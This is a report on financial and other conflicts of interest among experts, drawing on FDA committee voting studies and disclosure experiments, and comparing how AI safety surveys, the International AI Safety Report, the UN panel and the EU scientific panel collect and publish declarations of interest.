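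Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug (interval 1.03 to 1.17). The link was strongest among people with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, at 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28), which is surprising because someone voting out of simple self-interest ought to oppose a rival product. For ties to the maker itself, the figure was 0.74, but it came from only 11 meetings, and the interval (0.39 to 1.39) is too wide to show whether those ties made a vote for the drug more or less likely. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might already have screened out people with the most serious ties to the maker, and that people who work for any drug company might tend to view the industry favorably.

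Excluding the conflicted members would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have reversed the result at any of them. It can change the result when a vote is close, however. In 2005, just after the period of the study, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

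The research came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure rules, so the researchers had a position to defend. But the analysis doesn't look slanted. They reported the awkward result about competitors, and the people entering votes into the database could not see who had a conflict.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) addresses the puzzle about competitors with a larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the maker's favour as members with no ties (p = 0.03). For members who had served on advisory boards for the maker alone, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties (p = 0.005). Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ reliably from members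 with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48).

Odds ratios make differences in voting rates look larger than they are. If 60% of members with no ties vote yes, an odds ratio of 1.49 implies that about 69% of those tied only to the maker do. An odds ratio of 4.97 implies that about 88% of the maker's own advisers vote yes, a difference large enough to change the decisions of many committees.

These results give some support to being lenient towards experts with links to many companies, an approach WHO had just dropped from its handbook. The support is not conclusive, because a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another do not show that the groups differ.

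A later study of the same committees, Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a significant negative link under a broader definition. An expert's characteristics, including level of expertise, predicted votes better than money did. They also found that after Congress passed a law that in effect excluded conflicted members, presumably contrary to what Congress wanted, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose.

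### Why the cause is hard to establish

A link between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations can be due to confounding, where a third factor produces the link. Suppose a company develops a drug that works, runs large trials and pays leading specialists to help. Some of those specialists later join a guideline panel, which recommends the drug because the trials went well. A comparison of guidelines would find conflicted panel members and a favourable recommendation together, although the money had no effect on the panel's judgment. Of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed, 15 were open to confounding, usually because they compared documents about different drugs or different patients. The certainty of the evidence was low or very low under GRADE.

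Comparing members of the same committee controls for the quality of the drug, but not for differences between the members. Companies want the best advisers, so their consultants may know more than their colleagues and vote differently for that reason. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the FDA committees, addressed this with a statistical model that estimated each member's skill separately from the bias associated with their ties. Companies may also prefer to hire experts who already like their products, in which case the opinion came before the money. Knowing when the ties began would help show which came first, but as Norris and colleagues pointed out, financial disclosures often lack dates.

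Some errors can make the effect look smaller than it is. Eleven of the 21 studies relied entirely on authors' own disclosures, and a review that Lima and colleagues cite found undisclosed financial conflicts in 32% of guideline authors. If a third of the people counted as having no conflicts do have them, the comparison will understate the difference between the two groups. Comparisons within a committee also miss any influence that conflicted members have on the other members. To check for this, Lurie and colleagues tested whether committees with more conflicted members voted for more drugs, and found no relationship.

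Researchers have compared two editions of the American chest physicians' guideline written under different conflict-of-interest rules. This holds the topic fixed, but the evidence and the panel may also change between editions. Assigning conflicts to some experts at random would avoid this problem, and although no one is going to do that on a real guideline panel, it is easy to do in a laboratory.

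### What happens when advisers disclose

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment on disclosure that he ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore on 147 Carnegie Mellon University students. Some students were advisers and could examine a jar of coins closely. Others read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then estimated the coins' value. All estimators were paid for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, but the rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The experimenters disclosed this conflict to half of the estimators who received advice from the second group. Each adviser also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

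| Average over six jars (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Because the conflict was assigned at random, the difference between the first two columns is good evidence that money changed the advice. The advisers' private estimates differed little between groups, and those differences could be due to chance. So most of these advisers knew roughly what the jar was worth and told the estimator a higher figure. This is mildly encouraging for anyone collecting forecasts, since it suggests that people can give more honest answers when they are paid for accuracy. A bonus of up to $2 was enough in a coin-guessing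 game, but it might have less effect on an engineer with shares worth millions.

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who knew that the estimator had been warned of the conflict exaggerated by about $7 over their private estimate, compared with about $3 when the conflict was secret. Cain suggests that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the estimator to discount it, or may feel less guilty because the estimator has had fair warning. Estimators did discount the advice more after a warning, but only by about $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4.

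In the last two rows, the estimators' average answer with disclosure was almost exactly right, but their errors were the largest. The students tended to undervalue coins, so inflated advice happened to pull the average towards the true value, while individual answers varied widely around it. Because of this coincidence, the coin experiment is a poor guide to how much disclosure harms the person advised.

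A second experiment involved 261 people and the sale prices of houses. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. A direct replication has since found the effect on advisers again, but little or no sign of the effects on the people they advised.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs. One person chose between two lotteries, A and B, and the other gave advice. The chooser could see the prizes in both lotteries, and almost everyone preferred those in A. In the conflicted pairs, the adviser won something only if the chooser picked B.

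When the adviser did not disclose that they would get a prize if the chooser picked B, 42% of choosers picked it. When the adviser disclosed this, 76% did. Among choosers who had been steered towards B, disclosure lowered trust in the advice but also made them more uncomfortable about rejecting it, because they took the disclosure as a request for a favour. The effect persisted with larger prizes. In a second experiment with a top prize of $50, 30% picked B without disclosure and 75% picked it with disclosure.

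In a third experiment, choosers learned of the conflict either from the adviser or from a note in their own instructions. Of those who read the note, 53% picked B, compared with 75% of those the adviser told face to face. The evidence for this difference is weaker (72 pairs, p = 0.05), but Sah and colleagues also found that the pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

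At the Institute of Medicine, panel members discuss their conflicts with each other, which is close to the face-to-face version. At WHO, staff summarize the conflicts for the panel, which is closer to the note. If the lottery results carry over, WHO's way is safer, and a private vote would be safer still. They may not carry over completely, because the pressure on a panel could be stronger. The people in Pittsburgh were strangers playing for shopping vouchers, while panel members are colleagues who may need each other's goodwill for years. A panel member who gives way to a colleague also doesn't lose a prize, because the harm falls on patients.

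Later experiments have been more favorable to disclosure. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it could reduce bias as well as increase it. When advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, having to disclose reminded them of that and improved their advice, but it made the advice worse when they thought everyone looked after themselves. Doctors and safety researchers would both claim the first norm. Conveners could word a survey invitation to influence whether an AI company's staff see the survey as a place to serve the public or to represent their employer, though nobody seems to have tried it.

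Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, question the more hopeful results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has an intellectual interest in their holding up, but the objection is fair, because an expert who sincerely believes a biased answer is much harder to discount than one who is lying.

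Disclosure may also have no effect. Scientific journals ask authors to declare their interests partly so that reviewers can take them into account. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and elsewhere tested whether reviewers do this with real submissions, as Maderer (2019) reports in *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*. Seeing the disclosures changed neither the reviewers' recommendations, even for papers whose authors had reported conflicts, nor their ratings of seven other things, such as methods and objectivity. Readers of a survey's headline number have far less information than these reviewers, who were trained and had the paper in front of them.

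Conveners still need declarations of interest to decide whom to invite and who should vote. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that a convener can publish a list of interests and leave readers to correct for any bias.

### AI experts grouped by employer

A reader who learns that a third of a survey's respondents work for frontier developers has to guess how much to adjust the result, and in which direction. Conveners can remove some of the guesswork by reporting those respondents' answers separately.

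The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. It invited 92 experts to rate statements about the safety practices that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) should follow, and 51 replied. On average, respondents who worked at these companies agreed with the statements more than respondents from universities and civil society did.

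This result is the opposite of what we would expect if employees resisted rules for their employers. But it doesn't show that employment has no effect, because the same confounding problems apply. The AI company employees a governance researcher would invite probably work on safety or policy, and they may have joined because they cared about it. Their companies may already have been following some of the practices. A large company might also welcome requirements that a smaller rival would struggle to meet. And the 41 people who did not reply could have included employees who thought the whole list excessive.

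Newer surveys divide their experts in other ways. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. But "industry" is a much wider category than frontier developers. An engineer at a bank that uses chatbots has little to gain from a forecast that AI is safe, and averaging that engineer's answers with those of a developer's shareholders could hide a difference.

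Finding no difference is also what one should expect from small samples, even when a difference exists. Take 51 respondents and suppose that 17 work for developers and 34 do not. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is fairly evenly split, the uncertainty in the gap between the two groups (its standard error) is

√(0.25/17 + 0.25/34) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or roughly 40 points. For example, the survey could reliably detect a difference if 30% of outsiders and about 70% of employees wanted to delay the release of new models, or if 70% of outsiders and 30% of employees did. Adding respondents reduces the detectable gap only slowly. If a survey had 272 respondents, as Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study did, and a fifth of them worked for developers,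 the smallest gap it could reliably detect would be about 21 points.

The effects in medicine are much smaller than this. When Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled 17,816 individual votes from FDA committees, conflicted members were 1.14 times as likely to vote for the product (interval 1.07 to 1.21). If 60% of unconflicted members voted for a product, about 68% of conflicted members would. A survey would need around 500 people in each group to detect a gap of about eight points, and it isn't clear that 500 employees of frontier developers would answer one about their employers' risks.

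Asking more questions only partly helps. Testing 50 statements separately will produce two or three statistically significant gaps by chance, and correcting for that makes a real gap harder to find. Averaging across statements gives a steadier measure of each person's general attitude, but the sample is still 51 people.

An effect too small to detect can still change a survey's result. Suppose the same 51 experts each estimate the probability of some disaster, with answers that typically vary by 25 points around the average, and suppose the 17 employees all give answers 10 points lower than they otherwise would. The survey's average falls by more than three points, but a comparison of the two groups would detect the bias only about one time in four. Most small shifts in an FDA vote don't change its outcome, as the 76 meetings showed, because the count has to cross a threshold, but any such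 shift in a survey's answers changes the average.

A convener who reports "no significant difference by employer" should also report the confidence interval for the difference, which in a sample of 51 will usually be wide enough to include a serious bias in either direction. Questioning the same people repeatedly gives slightly better evidence, because organisers can see whether members' forecasts change after they join or leave a developer. This holds the person constant, although people may also change jobs because their views have changed. Once the outcomes are known, organisers can check which group's forecasts were closer. Researchers who study guidelines rarely have a right answer to check against, but AI safety researchers often will for forecasts over one or two years.

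## How AI safety surveys and panels handle interests today

The medical rules suggest five questions about any exercise that relies on expert judgment. Did the experts declare their interests? Did the convener publish the declarations? Was the person in charge free of conflicts? Did anyone with a conflict step aside? Who paid for the exercise?

Much about how AI safety surveys and panels handle interests is unknown, because few organisers write about it. Organisers may collect declarations without mentioning them in their reports, and WHO keeps its own experts' forms confidential. If a report doesn't mention declarations, the answer is therefore unknown rather than "no".

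### Surveys and forecasting panels

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the research priorities survey by O'Brien and colleagues. It invited 515 people, and 53 of them rated at least one of the 105 areas. Questions about respondents' backgrounds were optional, and 43 people completed them.

The anonymity of the answers matters more than usual because each area had so few raters. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, and an area needed only three ratings on each scale to enter the ranking. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with three ratings for importance and four for tractability. With so few ratings, one specialist's generous scores can move an area several places.

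The instructions encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well. That is sensible for getting informed answers, but it also means that the people rating each area are those with the most to gain from a high rating. By contrast, members of the European encephalitis panel did not rate the quality of their own studies.

Interests could also have affected the survey before the ratings began. About 15 experts advised on which areas to list, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own judgments in revising the list may have introduced bias. Funders who read the survey won't see an area missing from the list, however fair the ratings are. One of the eight authors works for Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that channels donations to charities, and the survey gives advice to funders. A medical panel would expect that tie to be declared, even though it doesn't obviously favour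 any research area.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's survey handled identity more carefully. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked respondents which sector or sectors they worked in. Respondents gave their names in a separate questionnaire, so their names could not be matched to their views. Of the 51 respondents, 33 agreed to appear in a public list with their affiliations.

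This arrangement means that nobody can check how people with a particular interest responded. Sector is the exception, because that question was asked together with the questions about safety practices. A question about shares in a frontier developer could have been included there too. But small surveys can't add many such questions without making respondents identifiable. A woman who works at a frontier developer, holds shares and used to work in government may be the only such person in a sample of 51. Schuett and colleagues withheld all their demographic data for this reason.

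In the survey's published averages by sector, staff of the AI companies scored 1.54 across the 50 proposed safety practices, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they exaggerate the strength of the evidence because the test treated the 2,285 individual ratings as though each came from a different person. Someone who likes rules in general will agree with most of the 50 statements, so that person's ratings are closer to one observation than to 50. The gap between the averages is real for these respondents, but it is much less certain that it would appear again with a different set of 51 respondents.

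A forecasting panel can keep track of interests more easily than either survey because the same members answer repeated rounds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared answers on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by professional group, so it must know at least which group each member belongs to. It could ask members to update their interests in each round, as some medical panels do at each meeting. It is unclear whether the Institute asks members for details about their employers, or about their shares and grants.

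### Consensus reports

Consensus reports usually name their contributors. The Singapore Consensus, published in 2025 and again in July 2026, also gives their affiliations. An affiliation shows a person's main job but not their other interests, such as a developer's grant that funds a professor's laboratory or shares that a civil servant kept from an earlier job. It is unclear whether the organisers asked about these interests.

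Recusal would also be hard to verify in a text of this kind. A guideline panel's minutes can record that a member left the room before a vote. But when a group negotiates wording, a contributor can get a sentence softened by commenting on a draft, and only the people who saw the earlier version will know.

The *International AI Safety Report* began with principles and procedures set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). These include a rule that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". WHO backs a similar rule with a form, an assessor and a committee that can block publication. The British document has none of these, and its only detailed procedure is for settling disagreements about content.

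The British procedures give the chair unusual power. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and decides the report's scope and final wording. An advisory panel of representatives nominated by governments and the UN comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, the chair decides, though anyone who still objects can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The chair of a clinical guideline panel has only one vote among perhaps 15, yet is subject to the strictest membership rules in medicine. The British procedures contain no rule about the chair's interests beyond the general principle of transparency.

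These rules covered the two instalments of the first report, and the UK government wanted them reviewed before any later report. The commitment to transparency therefore applies to the 2026 edition only if it was kept after that review. It is also unclear whether the 2026 edition publishes its contributors' interests.

### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research on AI for governments. They serve for three years, and the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid.

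The panel's disclosure rule became firmer during negotiations. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". A later draft, also from the United Nations (2025), changed "encourages" to "requires" but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the panel, kept both changes. It requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, both when nominated and, if appointed, for as long as they serve.

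Under the resolution, candidates disclose their conflicts of interest, whereas WHO experts disclose their interests and WHO decides which ones conflict. A candidate who sincerely believes that some consulting work is harmless can therefore leave it out. The resolution also doesn't assign anyone to assess the disclosures, and it doesn't require the UN to publish them. Its rule for the two co-chairs is geographic, requiring one from a developed country and one from a developing country. However, no more than two members may share an affiliation, which prevents any single company from dominating the panel.

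The resolution contains no rule on recusal, but panel members are subject to one because of their legal status. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they are "experts on mission", so the general rules in the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) apply to them. Under these rules, an expert may not help manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if the expert or the business could benefit from the expert's UN position. An expert in that situation must either sell the interest or formally withdraw from the matter.

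This rule is formally stricter than the Institute of Medicine's standard, which doesn't require recusal, but it has serious gaps when applied to AI. The regulations cover everyone from human rights rapporteurs to members of the International Law Commission, and they work best when a conflict affects one matter among many. An expert with shares in a large AI company has a stake in most of a report about AI, so withdrawing from everything that affects the company would leave that expert with very little to do. The official commentary also softens the duty, since experts are to excuse themselves only "if practicable". The rule concerns business interests, so a research grant or a long public campaign for one policy would probably fall outside it.

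Experts file financial disclosure statements only if the Secretary-General asks for them, and the statements stay confidential. The Secretary-General decides whether there is a conflict, after consulting whoever appointed the expert. It is unclear whether the Secretary-General has asked any of the 40 members for a statement, or whether any member has stepped aside from part of the work.

The appointments to the UN's AI panel drew political objections. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General nominated 40. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative objected to "the nontransparent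 way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General replied that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised concerns about an expert whom Russia had nominated. This was a complaint about a conflict of interest. When governments appoint a panel's members, loyalty to a state is an obvious secondary interest. Medical rules offer little help with it because they mostly concern companies and careers. The UN's main protection against it is a signed promise not to take instructions from any government.

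Company ties are easier to see, because the United Nations' *Panel Members* page gives a short biography of each member. One leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, one leads AI research at Google DeepMind, one is a research director at Meta and one is chief scientist at Salesforce. The page also lists a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank, and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the 40 members hold their main job at a large American technology company.

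Four in 40 is well within the Institute of Medicine's limit, which allows a minority of members to have conflicts. WHO would have excluded nearly all current employees of companies with an interest in the subject. Both comparisons are limited, because the two- or three-sentence biographies don't mention shares, consulting fees or grants. Some of the professors on the list could have larger financial interests than the Microsoft employee, and readers have no way to find out.

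Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also describes how the panel came to have so few rules. Governments broadly agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies but disagreed about its independence from governments. Developing countries wanted states to have a modest role, which richer countries opposed. They couldn't settle on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs now have to work out the panel's procedures, and may have to write the conflict-of-interest policy that would apply to them. At the UN-backed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a meeting of all member governments decides that policy.

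The panel first met in March 2026 and produced its preliminary report about three months later. The report's one-paragraph section on independence cites the members' promise and the 2002 regulations but contains no individual declarations. The donors, acknowledged on a separate page, are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The founding resolution also invites companies to contribute, provided that contributions are public. This is more permissive than the policy of WHO, the UN's own health agency, which refuses commercial money for its guidelines, although no company appears among the panel's donors so far.

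Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that naming donors is different from managing their influence. The panel's report doesn't give the size of the donations, the conditions attached to them, or how much was money and how much was in kind. They add that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the UN to publish every member's declaration and to set up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules for recusal.

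Industry-funded trials can mislead even a panel without conflicts of interest, and AI has a similar problem. The panel warns that AI developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet much of the panel's own evidence on what AI can do comes from developers or people close to them.

The critics disclose their own ties. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither tie gives an obvious motive for attacking the panel, and the facts about missing declarations are easy to check. The critics do ask for recusal rules without mentioning the one in the 2002 regulations. The panel lacks a version of that rule written for AI and a way for outsiders to see whether anyone follows it.

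The UN's description relies heavily on disclosure. In its FAQ, the UN says that members must disclose their interests "to safeguard impartiality". WHO, also part of the UN system, warns its staff that disclosure alone is inadequate. Readers also get no benefit from a disclosure they never see, although it could help whoever assigns the drafting.

### The EU panel

The European Union's scientific panel has much more detailed rules, with good reason. Its 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. A simple majority can formally alert the Office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and require changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. A vote by 31 members could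 therefore cost a frontier developer a good deal of money.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) urged the Commission, which was then drafting the panel's rules, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The resulting rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), partly meet this request. They bar members from being employed by an AI provider during their term and from having contractual relationships with providers that could affect their independence.

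The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) states the ban more broadly than the regulation does. It applies the ban as soon as an expert applies and omits the qualification about affecting independence. Read literally, it would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because that is a contract with a provider. The AI Act's definition of a provider, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers public bodies as well as companies, so some university employees could be excluded too. The regulation's wording is more workable, though it leaves officials to decide which contracts matter.

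Applicants must fill in a declaration form, and the Commission rejects anyone who leaves it incomplete. The form asks about:

- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work in the past five years
- taking part in an organisation's decisions, or voting on its scientific advisory board, in the past five years
- research support in the past five years, whether for the applicant or for the research organisation they belong to
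- current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, or with at least 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- expert testimony, and positions in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion, in the past five years
- relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents
- anything else that could appear to undermine their independence

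The form covers non-profit organisations and governments as well as companies, so a safety researcher would have to declare a grant from a philanthropic foundation that works on AI. Many corporate disclosure forms would miss such a grant. The question about research support also covers institutional conflicts, because it includes money that went to the applicant's laboratory or university. The form is less effective at identifying intellectual conflicts. Someone who has written ten papers arguing for a halt to AI development, but has not testified or held a post as an advocate, could reasonably answer "no" to the question about opinions.

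The rules treat money unevenly, much as WHO's do. A current employee of a frontier developer cannot serve, but an engineer who left a week before applying could, at least in principle, and could keep any shares. The form would disclose the recent job and the shares to the Commission, but neither automatically disqualifies the applicant. The form does not cover investments that the applicant has recently sold.

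Commission staff then decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. They also search public information, such as an applicant's publications, for conflicts. This goes further than WHO's check, which compares the form with a curriculum vitae, and is probably worthwhile because the NICE audit found many undeclared interests in public records. If the staff find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. These restrictions can bar a member from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from discussing or voting on particular items.

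The Commission must publish each member's declaration and curriculum vitae, which makes this the only one of these exercises with a clear duty to publish individual declarations. According to the call, however, the Commission takes technical measures to keep the forms out of search engine results and commits to publishing them only while the member serves. Researchers often audit medical guidelines years after publication. Anyone who wanted to audit this panel that late would have to save the forms while its members were still serving.

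The panel has no equivalent of medicine's extra rules for chairs. It recommends a chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints the chair under the same conflict rules as ordinary members. The ban on employees rules out the most serious conflict, but a chair could still have large investments or a grant from an interested body. The regulation has further safeguards for the members who draft the panel's opinions. The Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns this work, and a member whom it also hires to evaluate a model may have to give up a related task on the panel.

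The Commission pays the members who do the drafting, and the Commission and its research centre provide the staff who manage conflicts of interest. This keeps company money out but makes the panel depend on the body it advises, which could matter if members wanted to criticise how the AI Office enforces the law.

The European Commission opened applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 appointments almost a year later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Since companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading models, this quota probably made it easier to find people who don't work for those companies. The Commission has published the members' names, but it is not clear whether it has posted all of their declarations or restricted anyone's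 role.

### The five questions side by side

The EU panel, whose decisions can cost a company money, has the strictest rules. The surveys have the fewest, which is understandable because nobody has to act on a survey. But an undeclared interest is hardest to correct in a survey. In the table, "not established" means the answer is unknown, not "no".

| Exercise | Interests declared? | Declarations published? | Lead free of conflicts? | Recusal? | Who paid? |
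|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities survey, 2025 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Optional background questions; anything further not established | Individual answers anonymous | Not established | Respondents rated fields they knew, including their own | Not established |
| Safety practices survey, 2023 (Schuett and colleagues) | Sector of work; anything further not established | 33 names and affiliations; averages by sector | Not established | Not established | Not established |
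| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Professional group; anything further not established | Results by group | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Not established | Affiliations; anything further not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| International AI Safety Report | 2024 principles ask for transparency about interests; collection not established | Not established for the 2026 edition | No specific rule in 2024; not established in practice | No rule in 2024; not established in practice | Not established |
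| UN panel | Required at nomination and afterwards | Not required; none in the July 2026 report | No specific rule; not established in practice | General UN rule to sell the interest or withdraw; use not established | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; amounts not given |
| EU panel | Required, on a detailed form | Required; full publication not established | Same rules as for members; not established in practice | Case by case; use not established | European Commission |

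## What an AI safety expert should declare, and how to assess it

WHO's declaration form asks every expert about work for tobacco companies, whatever the meeting is about, because WHO wants to counter that industry's influence. A form for AI safety experts needs to ask about the ties that are common in their field, which depend on who employs and funds them.

### Who employs and funds the experts

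Estimates of how many safety researchers work for developers vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 604 full-time staff in technical safety research, 15% of them at four developers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It also counted about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, of whom only 20 worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. The author estimated team sizes from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and said the developer figures could be too low.

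A Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), reached a much higher figure. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. The count has no clear definition of a safety job, so it may include policy staff and content moderators. If all 373 were researchers, developers would employ about 42% of the technical field.

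*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. It found that 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. On the lower estimate, safety researchers are no more likely than other AI researchers to work for a company with a stake in the answer.

The rest of the safety field depends heavily on a few donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, and estimates how much each gives. These are the largest:

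| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Not stated; it also makes for-profit investments |
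| Astralis Foundation | Not stated | $100 million | More than a dozen donors; refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |

A researcher can truthfully declare no funding from AI companies and still depend almost entirely on one couple's fortune, through Coefficient. Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total on Manifund's list and is expected to give more than half of the 2026 total. These shares are rough, because some grants appear twice and Coefficient's 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general.

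### Salary and shares

Employees of a frontier developer have two separate financial interests. Their salary depends on keeping their managers' approval, while the value of their shares depends on how well the company does. A rule that delayed new models could reduce the value of an engineer's shares without affecting their job.

WHO's form covers stock options as well as shares, which is important for start-ups because they often pay staff partly in options. Experts can leave out pension and mutual funds that are widely diversified and outside their control. That exemption makes sense for AI too, even though large technology companies make up a good part of many index funds, because almost everyone with a pension would answer "yes" to a question about index funds.

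The form covers only current investments, so an expert who sold a large holding last week doesn't have to declare it. WHO (2020) closed this gap in its form for vaccine experts, which covers shares and options that the expert or a close relative owned at any time in the past four years, and includes the year in which the interest ended. The vaccine version is the better model for AI. Someone who has just sold shares may still feel loyal to the company or expect to buy more, and asking about past holdings discourages people from selling just before they fill in the form.

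### Consulting and paid evaluation

An expert can have a tie to a company without knowing it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch made the funding public only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a high score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

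If one of those mathematicians had filled in a declaration form that November, they would have listed a fee from Epoch and left out OpenAI. The convener can ask experts for the original source of a fee, but experts can report only what they have been told. The convener should therefore also ask the organisations that employ or pay them, especially those that test models.

### Grants, computing credits and access

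AI developers' research money often reaches academics through shared funds, which makes it hard to trace. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers including foundations, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to Manifund, no breakdown by backer is public. A professor with a grant from this fund can't say how much of it came from OpenAI, so the simplest rule is to declare every company that pays into the fund.

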